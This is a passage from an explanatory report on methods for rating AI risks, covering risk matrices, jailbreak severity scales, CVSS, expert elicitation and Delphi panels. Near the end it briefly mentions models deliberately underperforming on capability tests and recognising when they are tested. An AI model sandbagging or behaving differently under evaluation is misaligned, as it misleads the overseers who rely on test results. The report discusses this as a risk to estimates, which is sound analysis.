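Defined scales also leave a record that auditors can check against what later happens, even for rare events, if the organisation rates enough of them. Suppose a company places 200 independent hazards in a band that runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 over a model's life. If the ratings are right, between 0.2 and 2 of those hazards should occur on average. Ten occurrences would be strong evidence that the company rates likelihood too low. Auditors couldn't run this check if the company had rated the hazards "low" without defining the term. Even with a defined scale, the check would reveal little about the rarest catastrophes, because the expected number is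 close to zero whether the ratings are right or wrong.

Finally, experts can choose a band without claiming precision they lack. Two experts who estimate a probability at 0.2% and 0.7% can choose the same band without settling their disagreement, although two who estimate 0.9% and 1.1% might have to choose different ones. Many safety engineers see the choice between words and numbers as a practical matter. Smith (2012), in a conference talk also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, compared the strengths and weaknesses of verbal and numerical probabilities and recommended when to use each.

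### Whether definitions make people agree

Definitions help readers understand a rating more when they appear beside it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how 924 people interpreted the seven probability phrases that US intelligence agencies use. The agencies define "very unlikely", for example, as 5–20%. Some participants saw the range in brackets beside the phrase. Others could open a table of definitions or hover over the phrase to see its range, and a control group saw no numbers. On average, interpretations matched the official ranges 66% of the time with the numbers in brackets, compared with 32% in the control group. The table and the hover text brought no substantial improvement.

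Climate scientists have the same problem in many languages. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, studied 25 samples in 24 countries. Readers took the verbal ratings of the UN's climate panel to mean probabilities closer to 50% than its scientists intended. Printing numerical ranges with the words reduced the error. An AI developer that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" should expect many readers to imagine a much higher probability than it means. A glossary at the back of the report will probably not correct them.

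The evidence for the grid itself is weaker. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants. The experiments compared several matrix designs with plain text, and a matrix did not always convey the risks better. Labels that showed the unequal steps between levels helped people understand the matrix. None of the design changes affected participants' preference for reducing a risk's impact over reducing its likelihood. For non-specialists, clear labels may therefore matter more than the coloured grid.

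These experiments concern people who read ratings. Getting assessors to produce the same rating is harder, because they must agree about the hazard as well as the words. *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) examined how people rate the hazards of leisure activities and travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced the differences to beliefs and world views that the assessors seldom stated. If people disagree this much about familiar activities, definitions alone are unlikely to produce agreement about AI-enabled attacks.

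### A severity rating for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. Developers need to know quickly which reported jailbreaks matter most, and the outsiders who find them often disagree with the developer about this. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many frontier developers before release. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the companies listen but contest the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. With a shared scale, both sides would at least be arguing about the same questions.

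Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale at the end of June 2026, developed with partners in Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed rating the severity of a jailbreak on three dimensions: the capability it gives its user, its scope, and how easy it is to deploy. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

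Capability gain is similar to uplift and mainly affects severity. Ease of deployment affects likelihood more, because more people can use a jailbreak that takes little skill or effort. Scope can affect both severity and likelihood.

The rule for combining the dimensions can matter as much as the ratings. Suppose assessors rate jailbreaks from 1 to 4 on capability, scope and ease of use. One jailbreak gives dangerous help on a single subject and is hard to use, so it gets 4 for capability, 1 for scope and 1 for ease. Another gives modest help on several subjects and gets 2, 2 and 3. Adding the ratings puts the second jailbreak ahead by 7 to 6, and multiplying them puts it ahead by 12 to 4. Taking the highest single rating puts the first ahead by 4 to 3. Where the concern is mass-casualty weapons, there is a good case for letting the capability rating set a minimum for the overall score.

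### What CVSS raters disagree about

CVSS gives each software flaw a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, raters answer defined questions about how an attacker could exploit the flaw and what damage would follow, and each answer has a fixed numerical weight. For a flaw whose effects stay within the system that contains it, the two parts of the score are:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

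Exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *K* × *P* × *U*

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *V* reflects whether an attacker can attack remotely, *K* how complex the attack is, *P* what privileges it requires, and *U* whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. If the flaw has any impact, the score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

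Disagreement over a single yes-or-no question can change a flaw's label. Suppose anyone on the internet could easily exploit a flaw to take over a machine completely. Its impact is 5.87. If no user has to act, exploitability is 3.89 and the score is 9.8, which is "Critical". A rater who thinks that a user must first open a file changes *U* from 0.85 to 0.62, which lowers exploitability to 2.84 and the score to 8.8, which is "High".

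Such disagreements are common. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated several of the questions inconsistently, even for widespread types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 users rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed their severity ratings. So written definitions did not ensure consistent ratings even from the same person. Most participants knew about the system's problems but still considered it useful.

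It would be surprising if jailbreak raters did much better.

A jailbreak is harder to rate than a software flaw because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and an update can change how well the jailbreak works. Raters must also judge uplift, which has no equivalent in CVSS.

Security teams have also learned to distinguish severity from risk. They now supplement CVSS with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and with SSVC, a set of decision trees that lead to an action instead of a score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) examines all three systems for lessons about jailbreaks. One reasonable lesson is to record separately the severity of a jailbreak, the chance that people will use it and the developer's response.

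### A common hazard scale for US developers

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned US proposal from November 2026, would rate whole models, whereas a jailbreak rating covers a single weakness in a model's safeguards. It says that AI has "no common measuring stick" and that a handful of powerful developers write their own standards. Under the proposal, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

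This scale is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels. Nuclear facilities fall into three main categories based on how far the harm from a release could spread. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, to 4, for deadly agents that often have no vaccine or treatment. Both systems match precautions to the danger of the material without first requiring an estimate of how likely an accident is. An AI scale like these would therefore resemble the developers' capability thresholds more than a risk matrix, except that the government would write the definitions and every company would use the same ones.

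Shared, defined levels would make ratings comparable across companies. But a nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much of each radioactive substance it holds, which inspectors can measure, while AI assessors have no such direct measure. Checking the levels against past incidents would help most at the lower end, since there has been no AI-enabled catastrophe to use in calibrating the top. Six months is also a short time for this work. CVSS first appeared in 2005, and its maintainers were still making major changes in 2023, when version 4.0 replaced the formula with a system based on experts' comparisons of different flaws.

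The proposal would also place federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models, to check whether safeguards match each model's risk. These checks may matter more than the wording of the levels, because a company that scores its own models on a common scale still makes all the judgements.

### Rules for a better scale

Supporters of defined scales generally favour numerical definitions, which the experiments on probability phrases support. They also favour steps that rise by a constant factor, such as ten, because catastrophic risks differ so much in size. However, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox has shown that even a carefully built matrix can put some risks in the wrong order.

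Assessors should also give a written reason for each score. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, go further and replace the overall judgement with 64 factors that an assessor can document. Their scheme is for organisations outside the AI industry that use AI in their own work. To score the likelihood of a biased decision, an assessor records whether anyone has tested the system for bias, whether the application is new, and how often such incidents have happened before. Other factors, such as how many people a failure would affect, determine the impact score.

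An auditor can check these answers more easily than an overall rating of "likely". But the scheme adds up the factors, so its designer must decide how much a missing bias test counts compared with a history of incidents. This moves part of the judgement away from the assessor, which may make ratings more consistent, but a mistake in the weights will affect every assessment.

The last rule is to have two people score each hazard independently, before either sees the other's answer. The organisation can then measure their agreement, and a simple percentage can mislead when most hazards fall into one category. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement by chance:

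κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two raters sort 100 jailbreaks, each calls 20 severe, and they agree on 80. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The raters agree on only 10 of the 30 jailbreaks that at least one of them called severe.

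Written reasons are most useful in cases like the other 20. If the raters read the definition differently, the organisation can rewrite it. If they read it the same way but disagree about how attackers will behave, the organisation needs more evidence about attackers and should record both scores in the meantime.

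## The case for numerical estimates from tested experts

Supporters of numerical estimates treat a risk as a chain of quantities, such as how many groups will attack, how often, with what chance of success and at what cost. They ask experts for a range on each, and would ask two raters who disagree about how attackers will behave for the same estimates. Ideally, the experts have taken a test that shows how accurate their ranges tend to be.

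Splitting a risk into parts helps to locate disagreements, as it did with Anthropic's three factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives this as a reason for publishing specific figures even when they are very uncertain. Modeling an attack as a chain of steps also shows a developer which step most often stops the attack, and so where a new AI ability would make the most difference.

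### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear engineers have worked this way for half a century. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Fault trees work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while event trees start from one failure, such as a broken pipe, and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. In 1978 a review group told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

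The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five nuclear plants. Critics faulted the 1987 draft for its handling of expert opinion, so the NRC repeated that part with a more formal procedure and published the final version in 1990. Analysts had failure records for pumps and valves, but hardly any evidence on questions such as how much pressure a containment building would withstand during a meltdown, so they put those questions to panels of experts.

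The panel members were first trained to express uncertainty as probabilities. They studied and discussed the evidence, then gave their estimates in individual interviews as probability distributions with written reasons. The analysts averaged the distributions, drew repeated samples from them and ran each sample through the chain from the first failure to the effects on public health.

For the Surry plant in Virginia, the estimated average frequency of core damage from failures inside the plant was about 1 in 25,000 per year, with a 90% range from about 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 8,000. Even with a range that wide, a regulator can compare plants, find the failures that contribute most to the risk and see whether a limit falls within the range.

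NUREG-1150 is a good precedent for asking experts for numbers, but not for testing the experts. The analysts gave every panel member equal weight and had no measure of whose ranges were reliable.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, described a way to measure this in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. He called it the classical model because it treats each expert's accuracy as a hypothesis to test with classical statistics.

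Experts answer target questions, which are the ones the analyst cares about, and seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These should be the values that the expert thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

The three figures divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's percentiles are right, the true values should fall into the intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time over many questions. Write *p*ᵢ for these expected shares and *s*ᵢ for the shares the expert actually gets on *N* seed questions. The gap between them is:

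*D* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. For a perfectly calibrated expert, 2*ND* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with that distribution exceeds the expert's 2*ND*, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

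Suppose three experts, Ann, Ben and Cara, each answer ten seed questions. For Ann, none of the true values fall below her 5th percentiles, five fall between her 5th and 50th, five fall between her 50th and 95th, and none fall above her 95th. Her *D* is ln(0.5/0.45), or 0.105, so 2*ND* is 2.1 and her score is about 0.55. For Ben, the counts in the same four intervals are three, two, two and three. His 5th-to-95th percentile ranges should have contained nine of the ten true values but contain only four, so they are far too narrow. His *D* is 0.75, 2*ND* is 15 and his score is about 0.002.

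Cara gets 1, 4, 4, 1 and scores 0.83, the best possible result on ten questions. She beats Ann because a well-calibrated expert should be surprised about once in ten questions, and Ann never was. The test also penalizes one-sided bias, so an expert who got 0, 0, 9, 1 because the true values were always above their medians would score only 0.003.

An expert could achieve good calibration with ranges so wide that they are useless, so Cooke added an information score. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers the true value and every expert's answers, with a margin of typically 10% at each end. If *r*ᵢ is the share of the background range that lies in interval *i*, the information in an expert's answer is:

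Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

On a background range from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 10, 20 and 40 scores 0.88. An expert who gives 5, 40 and 90 scores 0.03, because they have said little more than that the answer lies somewhere in the range. The analyst averages each expert's scores over the seed questions, and uses a logarithmic scale for quantities that span several orders of magnitude.

An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, provided that calibration reaches a cut-off. Below the cut-off, the weight is zero. The analyst can fix the cut-off in advance, often at 0.05, or choose the one that makes the combined panel perform best on the seed questions. With invented information scores and a cut-off of 0.05, the three experts get these weights:

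| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |
| Cara | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 33% |

Ben's narrow ranges earn him the highest information score, but this does not make up for his poor calibration. The information score mainly affects the relative weights of experts who are reasonably calibrated, which is why Ann gets more weight than Cara. Besides removing poor performers, the cut-off ensures that experts who want the largest possible weight do best in the long run by stating what they really believe.

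The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for each target question. In the ransomware example, suppose Ann's mean estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds with the model's help is 1%, Ben's is 5% and Cara's is 2%. A simple average is 2.7%, which gives an expected harm of $35 million a year and a "high" rating. The weighted average is 1.3%, which lowers the expected harm to $15 million a year and the rating to "moderate".

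Ten questions are enough to show that Ben is poorly calibrated, but they provide little evidence about Ann. If both answered 20 questions with the same proportions of results, his score would drop to about one in a million and hers to 0.24, because by then she should have had about two surprises. Good seed questions are also hard to find for AI. An analyst could ask what share of hospitals paid a ransom last year, or how long intruders typically went unnoticed. These questions test knowledge of criminals who worked mostly without AI, and supporters and critics disagree about how well such a test predicts accuracy on new hazards.

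### SaferAI's method, step by step

An AI model is harder to break into components for risk analysis than a reactor. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. The nonprofit SaferAI avoids part of this problem by breaking down the attack instead and treating the AI model as a single unit. Murray and colleagues describe its method in six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling* applies them to cybercrime.

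The team first lists types of actor, target and attack. It then narrows the 560 possible combinations to nine scenarios by asking which are common, realistic and likely to change with AI. These range from espionage by a state agency to an amateur with a budget of $1,000 who redirects invoice payments. In one scenario, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million uses flaws in the public-facing software of small and medium-sized companies to attack them with ransomware.

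The second step turns each scenario into a chain:

Annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

The team breaks the chance of success into steps and multiplies their probabilities. It takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, and leaves out any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack. More detail makes each estimate easier, but when the modeller splits a question into particular routes, the estimate omits any route missing from the list. An expert asked only whether a gang will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often gangs get in by any route.

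Third, the team estimates each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using police reports, security companies' data and past cases. For the ransomware gang, five of the baseline probabilities are:

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator privileges | 70% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
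| Locking the victim's data | 80% |

Multiplying them gives about 11%. If AI added ten percentage points to every step, the product would be about 23%, so modest help at each step would double the gang's chance of success.

Some of the baseline data are poor. For this scenario, the sources give typical ransom payments from about $5,000 to $330,000, depending on the year and the type of victim, and the team assumes that the gang aims for about $100,000. An outside specialist reviews each baseline. To test whether reviewers would notice errors, Murray and colleagues gave one of them 12 probabilities, including three that they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is a sensible test, but it involved only one reviewer and only planted errors.

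The fourth step is to choose an indicator of what an AI model can do. The team picked two out of two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions and measures each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team selected five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark.

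Experts then estimate uplift for each quantity and task, assuming that the task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve and that the attackers have unrestricted access to the model. They give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They do this twice, with a discussion in between, following the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method. The team skips any step with a baseline of at least 85%, since AI could add little to it.

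The last step combines the estimates by simulation. The team fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, it uses one whose mean is:

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

The formula's result can differ greatly from the best guess. In the fictional hospital example, the typical damage was $50 million, but with firm limits of $5 million and $500 million, the formula gives $117.5 million. Expected harm rises from $10 million to $23.5 million a year, just below the threshold for a "high" rating, even though nobody's view of the hazard has changed.

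A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values along the chain. Repeating this thousands of times produces a distribution for the total. This distribution describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year.

### What the two panels estimated

SaferAI tried the approach on a single step before building full models. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) covers the step in which a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company tries to create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

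The pilot's organisers invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI, and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. They had 15 minutes for each of five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. The experts estimated that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. If nothing else in the chain changed, the second increase would multiply the expected harm by 1.6 to 2.6.

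Expert opinions diverged widely, partly because of how the question was worded. Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two experts who had misread it. This was reasonable because both experts later confirmed the misunderstanding, but with so few participants, each exclusion matters. Asking for numerical estimates does not remove the ambiguities of language that affect verbal ratings, but it can make them easier to notice.

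The full ransomware model required more work from its panel. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* reports that nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of five tasks across ten quantities, and each estimate consisted of four numbers and a written reason. Murray and colleagues say completing one such model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

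The nine disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while damage has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The greater disagreement about quantities suggests that better data on how many gangs exist may reduce the uncertainty more than another test of hacking skill.

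The team had no true answers to score the experts against, so it checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges. It used a rank correlation, where 1 would mean that the width of an expert's ranges always rose with their distance from the group. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts apparently recognised when they held an unusual view, while others gave narrow ranges regardless. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently having ignored it. Another gave the same figure for all five tasks.

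Seed questions could help to expose weaknesses like these, but neither panel used Cooke's method. Murray and colleagues gave experts simple calibration exercises as training, and the simulation picks each expert equally often. The AI studies have therefore adopted the chain and the ranges without testing the experts on seed questions. A correlation with the group's average cannot show whether an outlier is the only person on the panel who is right.

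The human panel estimated uplift for one of the nine scenarios, and panels simulated by a language model estimated it for the other eight. The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine. The largest proportional increase was in the scenario where an amateur commits invoice fraud. None of the four main factors dominated in every scenario, which counts against judging cyber risk by attack skill alone.

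Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The stated reason was that AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers down. But the simulated panels also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and removing a long upper tail lowers the mean even when the best guess stays the same. Some of the fall may therefore be due to the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

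### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying probabilities is safe only if the modeller has accounted for how the steps are related. In the ransomware model, the five baseline probabilities multiply to 11%, which is correct if the steps are independent. But if success depends only on skill, so that any gang able to pass the hardest step also passes the other four, the chance of success is 50%.

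SaferAI addresses this by asking experts to estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the attackers have completed the one before. The product of these conditional probabilities is exactly the probability of the whole chain, provided that reaching a step implies success at all the earlier ones. The method also relies on experts remembering that a gang already inside the network is probably more skilled than the average gang, and that its victim probably has weaker defences.

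Conditional estimates do not cover the links between a chain's main factors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. The fictional ransomware team assumed 60 attempts a year, a 1% chance of success and damage of $50 million, which makes $30 million a year before subtracting the baseline or counting safeguards. Suppose those figures are averages of two equally likely cases:

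| | AI helps a little | AI helps a lot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Chance of success | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Damage per attack | $25 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| Expected harm per year | $5 million | $90 million | $47.5 million |

The expected harm is $47.5 million rather than $30 million because the high values occur together. SaferAI captures some of this effect by tying the estimates to benchmark tasks and drawing all the values in a given run from the same expert. An expert who thinks AI helps a lot will tend to give high estimates throughout, and the simulation preserves that pattern. However, the simulation cannot capture correlations between values within each expert's uncertainty.

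In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They say that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But each correlation added to a risk model is another number that somebody has to guess. They note that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. They conclude that modellers should use fewer parameters, which is sensible while the evidence is limited.

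If testers fail to draw out an AI model's full abilities, or if the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that depends on the test results will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this error, once included as a parameter, would outweigh all the others.

### Pathways that nobody modelled

A chain of estimates covers only the routes to harm that somebody wrote down. Engineers can allow for the rest with a "leak" term, the probability that harm occurs by some route outside the model. If the modelled routes carry a 2% chance of a disaster and the others carry 3%, the total is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 4.9%. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they have not included every route.

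Their choice of scenarios adds to the problem because it favours attacks that have been common. They argue that entirely new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This argument is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, where most losses come from familiar methods, but weaker for catastrophes, since a new method may be what makes one possible.

Rare, very large losses have a similar effect. The experts give a range for the average damage, and few people can judge intuitively how much an extreme case adds to an average. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate such risks and recommend modelling extreme cases separately.

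According to Jackson and colleagues, the workshop's discussions suggest that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. A lower bound can still help a developer compare safeguards or find the most dangerous route, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, which requires an upper bound or a worst case.

But the cybercrime models also make two assumptions that raise their estimates, so they are not strictly lower bounds. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders do not respond. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* justifies these assumptions on the grounds that people can still get around the safeguards of leading models and that attackers tend to adopt new tools faster than defenders. A developer with strong safeguards could still fairly argue that the total overstates its risk, while a critic could point to the missing routes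 and argue that the total understates it. A modeller should state the likely direction of each error beside the total.

Wisakanto and colleagues try to miss fewer routes to harm by working through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools it can use and the parts of society it could affect. For events with little or no history, they recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of as single probabilities. This would bring the numerical approach close to a well-defined risk matrix, with a record of the reasoning behind each cell. Some workshop participants favoured combining many weak sources of evidence to get at least the order of magnitude right.

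### Benchmarks and real attacks

As in the hospital example, only the experts' judgement links test scores to harm. Cybench and BountyBench test technical skills, but the ransomware gang also has to negotiate with its victims, and the amateur fraudster has to deceive people. SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for such social skills, so experts had to infer them from success at hacking tasks. The experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. This may be because BountyBench is closer to real attacks, or because its five tasks covered a wider range of difficulty.

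The workshop's participants worried that models may recognise when they are being tested, that developers may game the tests, and that top scores soon become too common to distinguish models. Incident reports cannot easily replace these tests, because they seldom record whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers adopt AI, researchers will also lose the AI-free baseline against which they measure uplift.

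The modellers reply partly by proposing to gather better evidence. Participants wanted benchmarks built around specific attack scenarios, and they welcomed more open-ended tests such as the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses. Controlled trials can measure some steps in the risk model directly, by giving novice hackers a task with or without an AI model. Such a trial could check the estimate for one step, even though nobody can check the total. It could also supply seed questions about the effect of AI itself, which the field lacks.

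Another part of the reply is to use several models. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom built the SaferAI models, point out that climate scientists and epidemiologists combine models that rest on different assumptions. Two AI risk models might give different estimates of annual damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, which may be all a developer needs to know. But agreement between models is weak evidence if they are based on the same benchmarks and the same few experts' estimates.

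None of this would validate an estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened, and Jackson and colleagues concede that the workshop did not resolve the problem. For more frequent harms, a numerical model can at least be publicly shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before trials of AI assistance. One of their ransomware models already predicts that, once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data. They expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

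## The case for Delphi panels

A developer rating the risk of a catastrophe can seldom check its experts' accuracy against later events or good seed questions. Supporters of the Delphi method instead try to improve the experts' opinions. The experts estimate privately, read one another's reasons and then estimate again, so that they can find mistakes before anyone uses the result.

### An alternative to the committee

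Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and applied it to strategic bombing. Their paper *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) gives the method's aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. Khodyakov (2023) notes that such a consensus often substitutes for evidence that does not exist.

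RAND already had committees for this purpose, but *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) lists three problems with them. The person who talks most tends to sway the group, and psychologists had found no significant link between members' influence and their competence. Much of what people say in meetings has little to do with the problem. Members also feel pressure to compromise.

A Delphi exercise replaces the meeting with questionnaires. A facilitator asks every expert for the same numerical estimates, sends back the median and the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers), and lets everyone revise. Experts whose answers still fall outside the range must defend or reconsider them. The facilitator circulates their reasons anonymously, collects counter-arguments and asks for new estimates. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires.

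The fictional ransomware team could use this method to estimate the chance that an attack on a hospital succeeds with the model's help. Suppose seven experts answer as follows:

| Round | Estimates, from lowest to highest | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 1%, 1.5%, 4%, 6% | 1% | 2.1% |
| Second | 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5%, 3% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The expert who answered 6% misread the question. They gave the chance that a group succeeds at least once in its six attempts a year, which corresponds to about 1% per attempt. Revision lets them correct their answer. The expert who answered 4% has repaired hospital networks and knows that many still run old remote-access software. Feedback gives the others this information, and most of them raise their estimates. Anonymity helps if the 4% came from the most junior person on the panel, whom the others might have ignored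 in a meeting.

The median rises between rounds, but the mean falls because the misreading had inflated it in the first round. Dalkey favoured the median for numerical estimates. The median is always at least as close to the true answer as half the panel's estimates are.

Experts on a Delphi panel do not have to agree. Dalkey expected opinions to differ in the final round and saw this as protection against pressure to conform.

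RAND tested the method by asking students almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In one experiment, anonymous questionnaires gave the more accurate group answer on 13 questions and structured discussion on 7, a difference that could be due to chance. Across several experiments, Dalkey (1969) concluded in *The Delphi Method* that feedback improved group estimates more often than not, while face-to-face discussion usually made them worse. Students guessing almanac facts are a poor stand-in for specialists judging new weapons, so the case for using Delphi on AI also depends on later reviews of its accuracy.

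### IDEA and its four-step question

The SaferAI studies used IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a variant of Delphi. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a private estimate. The experts then discuss their answers and make a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second set. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend IDEA to conservation scientists, who often have to make decisions with little data.

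In IDEA's four-step question, experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally their confidence in the range. Starting with the extremes encourages them to think of reasons the value might be low or high before they settle on a best guess. Because they state their confidence last, they can choose a range they find natural instead of working out where a 90% range would end. Murray and colleagues use the four steps to reduce overconfidence.

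Analysts can convert the experts' ranges to a common level of confidence. Suppose an expert gives a range of 0.5% to 4% with a best guess of 1.5%, and is 70% confident in the range. A simple rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, which produces a 90% range of about 0.2% to 4.7%. The conversion relies on the expert's stated confidence being accurate. If the expert's 70% ranges contain the answer only half the time, the new range will still be too narrow.

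IDEA differs from classic Delphi mainly in letting experts talk to each other directly. Conversation can expose a misreading quickly, and Murray and colleagues brought in experienced forecasters to question the experts' reasoning. But talkative members regain some of the influence they would lose with questionnaires, and the private second estimate only partly limits this.

An early RAND experiment resembled IDEA. Twenty-three people answered 20 almanac questions privately, revised their answers after seeing the group's median and quartiles, then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered privately again. The feedback made the group's median more accurate on 8 questions and less accurate on 4. Discussion added very little, improving the median on 9 questions and worsening it on 8. However, almanac questions are hard to misread, and the participants had little specialist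 knowledge to share. Discussion should help more when a question is several paragraphs long and each expert knows a different part of the subject.

Cooke's classical model weights experts by how reliable their ranges are on seed questions, whereas Delphi and IDEA try to improve everyone's estimates and usually count them equally. A Delphi or IDEA panel can therefore work without seed questions, but it then has no independent measure of who is reliable. Self-ratings are a poor replacement. Dalkey found no significant correlation between self-ratings and individual accuracy on questions with known answers, although groups of more confident people did slightly better than the whole panel.

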